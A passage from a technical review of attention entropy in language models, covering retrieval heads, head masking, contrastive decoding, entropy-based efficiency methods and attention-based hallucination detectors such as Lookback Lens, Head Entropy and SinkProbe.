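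In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) tested whether these groups correspond to different attention patterns. They recorded the attention weights in every layer of three Pythia models on 64-token passages. They then trained convolutional networks, which are good at finding local patterns in images, to identify a passage's group from these weights. They scored each taxonomy by the lowest F1 for any of its groups, so it scored well only if the networks could identify every group.

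The standard taxonomy, with a fourth group for passages the model had not memorized, scored 64.7 percent. The networks often confused rarely seen passages with the other two kinds of memorized passage. The best of 54 alternatives scored 89.0 percent with three groups: not memorized, guessed and recalled. A passage counts as guessed if it follows a template or if its second half overlaps heavily with its first.

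The new taxonomy has three groups instead of the standard four, which makes them easier to tell apart. Even after adjusting for chance, most of the difference remains. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification 100, the standard taxonomy scores about 53 and the new one about 84. But nearly all the improvement comes from merging the frequent and rare passages. A version that merged them but kept the old definition of a template scored 87.7 percent.

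For guessed passages, the most informative attention was in the lower layers, especially layer 6 of the largest model, where tokens attended to earlier copies of the same text. For recalled passages, the most informative attention was in the last few layers, where tokens attended to the tokens just before them. This fits Menta and colleagues' results, since making each token attend only to itself in late layers removes these short connections.

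Dentan and colleagues did not test this explanation by removing attention. Their networks may also detect repeated text rather than a separate kind of memorization, because overlap between the two halves both defines the guessed group and produces the diagonal lines in its attention patterns. A classifier given only the text might do just as well on that group.

Entropy doesn't depend on where attention goes, so it can't be used to distinguish a token that attends only to the previous token from one that attends only to itself, the difference that matters most for recalled passages.

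## Attention heads that retrieve text from the context

Language models copy text from their prompts, for example when they answer a question about a long document. Wu, Wang and colleagues found in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) that a few percent of a model's heads do most of this copying, and named them retrieval heads. These heads are a good test case for attention entropy because researchers know which words the heads should attend to.

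### How to find retrieval heads

The needle-in-a-haystack test hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question whose answer appears only in the needle. One needle is the statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten needle positions.

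They checked every head at each token of the model's answer. A head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model writes that same token. The head's retrieval score is

score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. Heads with an average score above 0.1 count as retrieval heads.

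In models from four families, only 3 to 6 percent of heads passed this threshold, and 45 to 73 percent never copied anything. The set of heads that pass hardly changes with further training. Head scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with those in its chat or long-context version. The correlation between families was below 0.1, but this doesn't show that the families retrieve differently, because the comparison seems to match heads by position, and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

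Some retrieval heads are active only part of the time. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads copied only certain words. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the active heads change as the model generates text, and that when researchers disable the active heads, other heads can't replace them. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that heads' retrieval scores hardly vary between documents in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Both findings can hold because a head can have a stable average score while copying only some of the tokens.

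### What masking shows

Masking a head means setting its output to zero, a form of ablation. When Wu and colleagues masked 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of all heads, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered the scores much less. A model might recall part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park, when only the strongest retrieval heads were masked. It gave fluent but false answers when more of them were masked.

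Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison in *DeCoRe*, using Llama 3 8B and a wider range of tasks. The more retrieval heads they masked, the less faithful the model's news summaries were to the articles. The correlation between the number of heads masked and faithfulness was −0.93, but it was −0.94 when they masked random heads. A correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, not how far they fall, so the scores themselves are more informative. The table's figures for random heads are averages over several random selections.

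| Task | None masked | 10 retrieval | 10 random | 50 retrieval | 50 random | 100 retrieval | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of summaries | 47.6 | 36.6 | 44.5 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 17.1 | 28.5 |
| Questions about an altered passage | 60.6 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 44.8 | 57.2 | 39.0 | 54.7 |
| Multi-step questions with passages | 69.8 | 59.9 | 69.7 | 47.4 | 64.9 | 23.3 | 44.8 |
| Trivia from memory | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 53.2 | 52.6 | 47.0 |

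The altered passages replace the true answer with a different name, so the model has to rely on the passage rather than its memory. Masking ten retrieval heads lowered the score on this task by 18 points, while masking ten random heads did not lower it. On trivia questions without a passage, masking 100 random heads lowered the score more than masking 100 retrieval heads. Retrieval heads therefore seem to matter mainly for using text in the prompt. The evidence from summaries is weaker, because the score with 50 random heads masked had a standard deviation of about 15 points.

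Models that process images also have retrieval heads. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), masking these heads reduced the score on questions about long documents from 48.2 to 5.7 percent. Masking random heads reduced it to 32.2 percent, so general damage to the model probably explains part of the drop.

### Learning from a masked copy

If masking retrieval heads makes a model less faithful to its prompt, the masked copy can show which words to avoid. Gema and colleagues run both versions and choose each next word from the distribution

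p ∝ exp[(1 + α) ln p_base − α ln p_masked]

This technique is called contrastive decoding. Suppose the normal model assigns two words equal probability, but the masked copy assigns the second word three times the probability of the first. With α = 1, the first word becomes three times as likely as the second. The method sets α to the entropy of the model's next-word distribution, not its attention entropy, so the correction is stronger when the probability is spread more evenly across words.

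Contrastive decoding raised the faithfulness of summaries from 47.6 to 66.1 and accuracy on altered passages from 60.6 to 66.1. Both scores of 66.1 are the best of ten settings, which masked between 10 and 100 heads. With random heads masked instead, the best average scores were 60.2 on summaries and 62.2 on altered passages. Much of the gain on summaries therefore came from contrasting the model with a copy that had any heads masked. A simpler method, which compares the model's predictions with and without the passage, did better on both tasks (67.2 and 74.2).

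Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, used a model with its retrieval heads masked to create training data. They first compared its errors with the normal model's on questions that need a paragraph-length answer. Both models made a similar mix of errors, most often incomplete answers. Masking is therefore a convenient way to produce realistic mistakes, but the similarity doesn't prove that inactive retrieval heads cause the normal model's mistakes.

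The RHIO method masks 100 retrieval heads to produce unfaithful answers, then trains the model on faithful and unfaithful answers, each with a marker for its type. When the trained model answers a question, contrastive decoding favors words that are more likely after the "faithful" marker than after the "unfaithful" one. Across five sets of questions, the supplied documents supported an average of 82.4 percent of the statements Llama 2 7B made with RHIO, compared with 73.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, as judged by an automatic checker. On one set, however, RHIO made the answers less complete. They contained 42.1 percent of the claims in the reference answers, down from 47.9 percent.

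In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) tested whether such training needs retrieval heads in particular. They trained models to prefer their normal answers to those from a copy with some attention heads masked, then tested them on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 46.4 to 48.7 when the copy's retrieval heads were masked, and to 47.2 when other heads were masked. Qwen3 8B gained slightly more from masking random heads (44.7 to 45.9) than from masking retrieval heads (44.7 to 45.6). Ma and Okazaki found larger gains in models where a few heads do most of the retrieval. Llama improved on these long inputs even though the training prompts averaged only 64 tokens.

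### Retrieval heads in newer models

Full attention requires a lot of computation on long inputs because every token can attend to all earlier ones. Many recent models are therefore hybrids, in which a few layers keep full attention and the rest either compress earlier text into a fixed-size state or attend only to nearby tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) identified retrieval heads in the full-attention layers of six hybrids, although it searched only those layers. In hybrids whose other layers attend only to nearby tokens, shortening the range of those layers made the retrieval heads start learning earlier in training.

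Michalak and Abreu (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*. They removed attention altogether from three hybrid models, and all three failed the needle test completely, even when the prompt repeated the text and question. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) converts a transformer into a hybrid by keeping the attention heads whose ablation harms retrieval and replacing the others with recurrent heads, which carry a compressed state along the text.

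The layers without full attention still help with retrieval. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, a full-attention layer looks up the value, but the three recurrent layers before it largely determine its query. Replacing the output of those three layers at the last token with their output for a question about another key made the model give that other key's value in 99 percent of cases.

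Removing what these three layers carry between tokens reduced the lookup layer's attention to the correct pair from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100 percent because later attention layers recovered the answer. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, the same intervention reduced accuracy to 13 percent. A detector that monitored only the main lookup layer would have raised a false alarm in the larger model.

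### Sharp attention and successful retrieval

Masking removes a head's entire output, so it shows that retrieval heads matter, but not whether their attention is sharp when they retrieve text or whether sharper attention would improve retrieval.

The retrieval score doesn't require sharp attention, because it depends only on which token has the largest weight. Suppose a head gives 2 percent of its attention to the correct token and spreads the rest evenly over 9,999 others. The head counts as copying that token, although its entropy is 9.12 nats, close to the maximum of 9.21.

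Some retrieval heads do have sharp attention. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained small models on abstract data and then on a haystack task. In one model, five of eight heads ended with an entropy of about 0.8 and the other three with about 3.0. But heads can contribute by attending to several places at once. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied a model that counts repeated items in a text and distinguished "targeted" heads, which find one occurrence, from "broad" heads, which attend to many. Counting accuracy fell to 7 percent when the four strongest broad heads were masked, and to an average of 15 percent when other heads in the same layers were masked. The small gap means much of the damage was not specific to the broad heads.

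Attention can also be sharp when a model fails. When the models tested by Wu and colleagues invented an answer, their retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token, the usual attention sink. In other failures, the heads focused on the wrong passage. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) found that three low-entropy heads in Qwen3-0.6B attended mostly to nearby words, while four high-entropy heads attended to words relevant to the problem. This finding comes from inspecting a few examples, but it supports the warning in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) that low entropy doesn't show that a head is attending to relevant positions.

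Michalak and Abreu tested how retrieval depends on attention to the needle, the passage the model has to find. They changed the attention weights in RecurrentGemma-2B, a hybrid model, while it wrote its answers. Setting all weights outside the needle to zero raised the score from 50.3 to 85.7 percent. When they also gave every token in the needle the same weight, the score fell to 3.7 percent, no better than when they blocked the needle entirely. Attention was confined to the needle in both cases, so retrieval also depended on how the weights were distributed within it.

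The increase to 85.7 percent suggests that removing distractions can help, but the researchers had to know where the needle was to do this. Lowering the attention temperature doesn't use that information, so it strengthens whichever tokens already have the highest logits, even if they are irrelevant.

*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with uniform sharpening, which lowers the temperature for all tokens. The DySCO method uses retrieval heads to choose relevant tokens at each step, then adds a constant to the logits of those tokens in every head, which raises their weights. In the test, a model must follow a path through a list of connections in the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent.

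| Model and prompt length | Unchanged | Uniform sharpening | Relevant tokens strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 4,000 tokens | 57 | 59 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16,000 tokens | 19 | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen3-32B, 16,000 tokens | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| Qwen3-32B, 32,000 tokens | 21 | 19 | 33 |

Uniform sharpening helped in three of these four cases, but strengthening relevant tokens helped more in all of them. Uniform sharpening had mixed effects on other tasks. On questions that combine facts from several passages, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46 to 51 percent, but on multiple-choice questions about long texts, it lowered the model's accuracy from 61 to 56 percent.

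When Ye and colleagues used random heads to choose the tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 20 percent on the path task at 16,000 tokens, about the same as without any change. The benefit therefore depended on choosing the right tokens. Their method can even raise entropy when most of a head's attention is on the first token, because strengthening many relevant tokens spreads the attention out.

### Using entropy to save computation

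Attention entropy may help a model process long prompts more efficiently. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish "rigid" heads, whose entropy stays below 0.00001 throughout a text, from "dynamic" heads, whose entropy varies. The same head can be rigid on one text and dynamic on another, so the method classifies heads separately for each prompt.

Their method, EntropyInfer, divides the prompt into segments and estimates each head's entropy from a coarse version of its attention. It then limits how many tokens the head processes in full. Rigid heads get a fixed budget B, and for dynamic heads the budget for segment i is

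Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ + 0.5 B (|Hᵢ − Hᵢ₋₁| / Hᵢ₋₁ − 0.4)

within set limits. A 60 percent change in entropy between segments, in either direction, adds a tenth of B to the budget, while a change of less than 40 percent reduces it. The method also discards less important tokens from memory, but only after the model has begun its answer, when it is clearer which tokens matter.

On prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, EntropyInfer was up to 2.39 times as fast as full attention. Its average score on a set of long-text tasks fell from 48.9 to 48.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 48.8 to 47.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. It scored higher on average than three rival methods, but they also differ from it in ways unrelated to entropy. The Qwen model's accuracy at finding the right passage fell more sharply, from 100 to 91.5 percent. A rival that also skips part of the attention computation while processing the prompt scored 91.0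 percent, while two that only discard tokens from memory afterwards stayed at 100. The loss therefore probably comes from skipping attention during prompt processing, and the entropy-based budget did not prevent it.

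## Detecting wrong answers from attention patterns

When a language model's retrieval heads don't attend to the relevant passage, the model often still writes a fluent answer that looks correct. Researchers have therefore looked for differences in attention weights between wrong and correct answers. Some detectors flag text that a supplied document doesn't support, while others flag wrong answers whether or not the prompt contained the facts. Most are small classifiers that take one or a few numbers from every attention head as input.

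### Early detectors

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a model straying from a document attends less to the document and more to its own words. For each head and each new token, they calculated

r = c / (c + g)

where c is the average attention weight on a token of the prompt and g is the average weight on a token the model has already written. They averaged these ratios over a stretch of text and gave the results from all heads to a logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input by a learned coefficient and turns the sum into a probability. The training data came from Llama 2 7B, which wrote 1,000 news summaries and answered 2,655 questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts.

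The table compares Lookback Lens with a hidden-state probe, a classifier trained on the vectors that one layer passes to the next. It gives AUROC on the task used for training and on the other task. "Marked passages" have known boundaries, and "windows" are consecutive eight-token pieces.

| Detector and training task | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
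|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states (layer 28), questions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Lookback Lens, questions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states (layer 28), summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Lookback Lens, summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

A working monitor has to use something like the windows, because nobody has marked the errors in advance. On the windows, the hidden-state probe was excellent on its own task but close to chance on the other. Lookback Lens scored lower on its own task and dropped less on the other, but its 0.66 there is still weak.

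The ratio also depends on the answer's length. Suppose a head always gives 90 percent of its attention to a prompt of 900 tokens and 10 percent to the answer. After 10 tokens of the answer the ratio is 0.09, and after 100 tokens it is 0.50, although the division of attention hasn't changed.

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to improve summaries. The model generated eight candidates for the next eight tokens, and the detector picked the one it scored as most faithful. The share of summaries without unsupported claims rose from 49.0 to 58.6 percent. Hidden-state probes used the same way gave 47.5 to 48.9 percent, so the extra candidates alone don't explain the gain. The method selects text by its attention pattern but doesn't change the attention itself.

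Sriramanan and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2024 with LLM-Check, which scores a text by how much its tokens attend to themselves. As Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) describe it in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, the attention score of a layer is the average of

ln Aⱼⱼ

over all heads and tokens, where Aⱼⱼ is the weight token j gives to itself. The score has no trained coefficients, and later papers disagree about how to read it. Yeats and colleagues associate hallucinations with higher scores. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats weak self-attention as the warning sign, and so do Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

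Training a classifier improves detection considerably. Binkowski and colleagues compared the plain attention score with a logistic regression trained on the same kind of self-attention measurements. Across 28 combinations of four models and seven datasets, the average AUROC was about 0.70 for the plain score and 0.79 for the regression.

*HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) found a similar gap with a more elaborate detector. It builds a graph from the strongest attention weights in each layer, tracks how loops in the graph appear and disappear from layer to layer, and trains a classifier on the result. On a set of generated encyclopedia passages, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 on three models, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for LLM-Check. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it caught 27 to 46 percent of the hallucinations, compared with 15 to 25 percent for LLM-Check.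 The LLM-Check figures come from its own paper, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same examples.

### One entropy value per head

Lookback Lens measures where attention goes, while Head Entropy, a method from Ostmeier and colleagues, measures only how spread out it is. For each head, Head Entropy calculates the 2-Rényi entropy of each row of attention weights and averages it over the answer's tokens. A logistic regression then uses these averages to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. A penalty on large coefficients during training sets many of them to exactly zero, so the detector uses only some of the heads.

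Ostmeier and colleagues motivate the choice of entropy with an argument about training. The derivatives of a row of attention weights with respect to its logits form the matrix

J = diag(p) − ppᵀ

which governs how strongly a training step changes the row. They argue that diffuse rows have a larger J, so training tends to disrupt them, and that sharp rows are more likely to reflect well-learned associations. They measure the size of J by its Schatten-2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and say that this norm rises with 2-Rényi entropy.

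The norm does not always rise with entropy. It is 0.50 for a row spread evenly over two tokens and 0.10 for a row spread evenly over 100. The sum of J's diagonal entries, 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ², does rise with 2-Rényi entropy, so a version of the argument still holds. Ostmeier and colleagues present the argument as motivation rather than proof, and they found that average entropy fell during the training of OLMo 2 1B, a model with public checkpoints.

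The experiments covered five models and three sets of questions. TriviaQA tests recall of general knowledge, HotpotQA requires combining facts from supplied passages, and MedMCQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Each detector was trained on up to 50,000 questions from one set and, for the out-of-distribution test, applied to the other two.

| Model | Head Entropy, familiar data | Lookback Lens, familiar data | Head Entropy, out-of-distribution | Lookback Lens, out-of-distribution | Head Entropy, question only |
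|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The two methods perform nearly equally on familiar data. Head Entropy does better on unfamiliar data, but most of that advantage comes from the two smaller Qwen models, and the difference on the largest model is only one point.

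High attention entropy in some heads raises the estimated probability of a correct answer, but in other heads it lowers it, so diffuse attention is not a general sign of error. Ostmeier and colleagues say that their theory doesn't fully explain this difference. The difference is a problem for the simple idea that sharp attention reflects knowledge of the answer. It also means that averaging entropy over all heads can cancel much of the signal.

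Detectors without labeled training data were generally worse and less consistent. For Llama 3.2 3B on the medical questions, LLM-Check scored 0.52, barely above guessing, while Head Entropy, trained on thousands of labeled answers, scored 0.72. But a very simple method that, like LLM-Check, needs no labels came within four points of Head Entropy. It averages the probability that the model gave to its own words, and it scored 0.68.

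Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, built a similar detector from Shannon's entropy. For each head, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention weights and a uniform row over the same T tokens, which works out to

D = ln T − H

A high D means sharp attention. Across three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, and 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. On school math problems it ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the model.

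The signal seems to be redundant across heads. When Van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest coefficients from the detector's inputs, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. No head was selected for all four datasets, and no head position for all three models. A fixed list of "uncertainty heads" is therefore unlikely to work for every subject.

Van Dijk's explanation is hard to test because a model that lacks knowledge might either spread its attention, since no token helps, or focus sharply on a misleading token. The wrong answers did contain more instances of extremely sharp attention. Van Dijk adds that names made up 73 percent of the words with the sharpest attention, but they also made up 67 percent of all the words in that analysis, and the sharpest group was the top 1 percent of 1,445 words, or only about 15 words.

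### Attention sinks as a warning sign

Binkowski and colleagues trace the signal to attention sinks. A token's sink score is the average weight it receives from itself and the tokens after it. Their detector, SinkProbe, sorts the sink scores in each head, keeps the highest few without recording which tokens they belong to, and gives them to a logistic regression.

A sink score measures how much attention one token receives from many others, which entropy does not capture. Every row has an entropy of 0 if every token attends only to the token before it, and also if every token attends only to the first one. But the first token has a very high sink score in the second pattern, while no token receives attention from more than one row in the other.

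SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. In 22 of those 23, it beat the next-best method by at most 2.2 percent, which is often less than the variation between test folds. Its average AUROC over all 28 combinations was about 0.82, compared with 0.81 for Lookback Lens and 0.80 for a method based on Laplacian eigenvalues. SinkProbe trailed by the most on math problems with Llama 3.2 3B, where it scored 0.757 and the trained version of LLM-Check scored 0.809.

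The paper also argues that earlier detectors are sink detectors in disguise. This is exact for one of them. The Laplacian method treats attention as a network and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the flow through it. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, that matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are simply its diagonal entries:

λᵢ = sᵢ − Aᵢᵢ

where sᵢ is the sink score of token i. For LLM-Check the connection is looser: attention that goes to a sink is not available for self-attention, so the score falls. Lookback Lens has no algebraic relation to sink scores, as Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge. The two can move together because each row of weights sums to 1, but that is true of any two statistics calculated from the same rows.

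The strongest sink in a head is almost always in the prompt and is usually the token that marks the beginning of the text. SinkProbe improves noticeably when it includes the next few sinks, which are more often in the answer and are mostly punctuation, spaces and formatting marks. When training favored a sparse solution, only 1 to 4 percent of the scores had nonzero coefficients, and the middle and final layers contributed the most.

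Sinks usually have short value vectors, but Binkowski and colleagues propose that SinkProbe relies on exceptions that receive heavy attention and have long value vectors. They compare the length of attention outputs in hallucinated and correct answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference peaked in the same middle layers as SinkProbe's coefficients, though other layers did not follow the pattern. This supports the proposal only indirectly, because an output can also be longer when the value vectors cancel less.

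Binkowski and colleagues say their results don't show that sinks cause hallucinations. They suggest testing this by suppressing sinks, for example by removing heads, and measuring whether the model makes fewer errors.

### What else the scores may track

A detector can do well by recognizing which questions are hard. Head Entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.74 from the question alone. Van Dijk found 0.77 on TriviaQA from the prompt alone, compared with 0.87 from the answer. This early signal could help send difficult questions to a stronger model, but it also means that a good part of the performance does not depend on how the model produced a particular answer.

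A detector might also score well by recognizing answers in the wrong format. Ostmeier and colleagues asked for answers of one to five words on HotpotQA and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The two Llama models wrote 48 tokens on average, while Qwen3 8B wrote 8. A long answer can hardly match a short reference. The main results did not change much under a more lenient measure of overlap, but that measure also penalizes extra words.

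Text length affects self-attention just as it affects maximum entropy. If a head spreads its attention evenly, its LLM-Check score is −2.1 on a 20-token text and −3.4 on an 80-token text, regardless of content.

Length may explain some odd results from Yeats and colleagues, who used templates to build answers with one known fault each. The answers covered multiplication problems, dates of historical events and counting words. The researchers gave the finished answers to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded its attention. The table shows the AUROC of LLM-Check's attention score across all three subjects, in the best layer for each fault.

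| Fault | How Yeats and colleagues produced it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Large factual error | Changed the number in the answer | 0.60 |
| Lack of confidence | Added a word such as "maybe" | 0.66 |
| Irrelevance | Paired the answer with a different question | 0.96 |
| Incompleteness | Cut the answer short | 0.83 |
| Incoherence | Repeated the answer with different numbers | 0.08 |

A score of 0.08 is far below guessing, because the incoherent answers had lower attention scores than the correct ones. The incoherent answers were also longer, while the incomplete answers were shorter and had higher attention scores. Length alone would lower the attention scores of longer answers and raise those of shorter ones. But it can't explain everything, because adding a word such as "maybe" tended to raise the attention score even though it made the answer longer.

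The result for factual errors is more worrying for a monitor in general use. Within one subject, the attention score separated large errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 for multiplication, 0.75 for history and 0.65 for counting. When Yeats and colleagues mixed the subjects, the AUROC fell to 0.60. It fell because typical scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a threshold that works for arithmetic would be wrong for history.

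They reduced this problem by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, calculated the attention score for each copy, and expressed the original score in standard deviations from the copies' average. For the smallest errors over all subjects, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.89. The method requires six more passes through the model and a way to find and alter the answer. Finding and altering the answer is easy when it is a number and much harder when it is a paragraph.

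Van Dijk tested most directly whether length explains the result. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, the lengths of the prompt and the answer, the number of digits and the final punctuation mark each predicted correctness no better than chance or had a weak association in the opposite direction. Length therefore doesn't explain that result. But TriviaQA answers are only a few words long. Length could matter much more in math problems, where solutions can run to hundreds of tokens, and van Dijk did not repeat the check there.

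In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) gave the models both a true and a false answer to the same question on most of the tests, which removed the influence of question difficulty. The score was the entropy of the last answer token's attention, averaged over the heads of one layer. On HaluEval-QA, where the prompt includes a passage with the relevant facts, false answers had more diffuse attention, and entropy in the first layer gave an AUROC of 0.941 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.902 for Mistral 7B and 0.866 for Qwen2.5 7B.

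This did not hold on three datasets without such a passage, where the AUROC was between 0.489 and 0.774 even when Aiersilan chose the best of three layers. The suggested reason is that a passage that supports the answer gives the model something specific to attend to.

A simpler explanation is that the false answers in HaluEval-QA may tend to be longer or to end in a different kind of token, which could change first-layer entropy regardless of whether the answer is correct. In the first layer, tokens have not exchanged information, so the last token's query depends only on that token and its position. The head can match it to similar tokens in the passage, but it can't compare the meaning of the whole answer with the evidence. Aiersilan did not control for answer length. Testing true and false answers matched for length and ending would help decide between the two explanations.

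These results are compatible with those of Ostmeier and van Dijk because Aiersilan averaged over heads and trained no coefficients, so heads with opposite effects could have canceled out. But the contrast suggests that much of what trained detectors pick up is either specific to certain heads or unrelated to the difference between true and false answers to the same question.

### Comparison with hidden states

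Aiersilan also trained probes on the hidden states, and they did far better than entropy. A linear probe on the best layer had an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000 on all four datasets. On HaluEval-QA, it scored at least 0.997 with every model. A small neural network hardly improved on the linear probe, which suggests that the relevant information is easy to extract.

The comparison favors the probes because they were trained on labeled examples and the entropy score was not. Aiersilan also picked the best layer for each dataset after seeing the results, although using one fixed layer per model would have lowered the result by at most 0.02. Each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, and the windows in Chuang and colleagues' experiment show how badly a hidden-state probe can do when the task changes.

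Ostmeier and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, finding that Head Entropy outperformed a probe on hidden states. From the question alone, Head Entropy averaged 0.74 and the probe averaged 0.63. But their probe used the final layer, and Aiersilan found that the best layers were near the middle of the Llama and Mistral models and in the second half of Qwen. A probe on a better layer might have matched Head Entropy.

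Van Dijk's comparison of attention divergence with a hidden-state probe gave mixed results. Divergence scored lower on TriviaQA (0.835 against 0.850) but higher on TruthfulQA (0.906 against 0.823). The probe's scores come from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), which probably used free-form answers to TruthfulQA, whereas van Dijk had the models choose a letter. Van Dijk's TruthfulQA sample also had only 216 questions.

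A fair test would train hidden-state and attention detectors on the same labels, let both use the middle layers, and apply them to new subjects. Until someone runs this test, hidden states seem better for a narrow, stable task, while some evidence favors attention statistics when the task changes.

### New models, access and cost

A trained detector relies on heads at particular positions, and these don't correspond to the heads at the same positions in another model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the lookback ratios at matching positions had a correlation of 0.04 between the two models. At one position in layer 30, the ratio was near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral.

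Chuang and colleagues tried applying a detector trained on Llama 2 7B to the 13-billion-parameter version. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the ratios of the smaller model's heads from those of the larger model, then ran the detector on the predicted ratios. The detector, trained on questions and tested on marked passages in summaries, had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.84 for one trained directly on the larger model.

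The LEMON detector treats tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the links between them. Its structure guarantees the same output when the heads within a layer are reordered, so it doesn't need to match heads across models. It also largely ignores a layer's absolute number, which is an approximation because layer order matters. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 16 models and six datasets, training the detector on some models and testing it on others. It beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 AUROC points at detecting hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. It also uses the probabilities of the generated words, so not all of its performance comes from attention.

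LEMON produces a score while the model is still generating an answer, so a service could stop a bad one before it is finished. It adds less than 8 percent overhead to generation. Head Entropy adds less than 1 percent, far less than generating several answers and comparing them or using a second model to judge the answer.

These figures assume that the attention weights are available, which is often not the case. All of these detectors need access to the model's internals, so outside users of closed models can't run them. Even the developer may not have the attention weights, because fast attention software computes them in small blocks and never stores the full table. For a text of 10,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B computes about 50 billion attention weights, which would take roughly 100 gigabytes to store at two bytes each.

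A detector based on entropy doesn't need the stored table. The 2-Rényi entropy of a row depends only on two sums over its logits,

H₂ = 2 ln Σᵢ exp(aᵢ) − ln Σᵢ exp(2aᵢ)

so the software could add them up as it goes. Someone would still have to write that into the attention code. Binkowski and colleagues say that SinkProbe would need specialized code as well.

Head Entropy also needs about 10,000 answers labeled right or wrong, and the weak out-of-distribution results suggest it would need new ones for each kind of question. Data cleaning can make a detector look better than it would be in use. Binkowski and colleagues excluded 2,468 of Llama 3.1 8B's 10,000 answers on HaluEval-QA because they were too long or the judge could not verify them, but a deployed monitor would have to score such answers too.

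### Choosing layers for contrastive decoding

Attention entropy can also guide a correction while the model writes. DoLa, a form of contrastive decoding, compares the next-word probabilities of the final layer with those calculated from an earlier layer of the same model. Among words that the final layer considers plausible, it scores each word x by

ln q_final(x) − ln q_early(x)

DoLa's score favors words that gain probability in the later layers, where factual knowledge supposedly has more influence. For each token, DoLa compares the final layer with the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from it.

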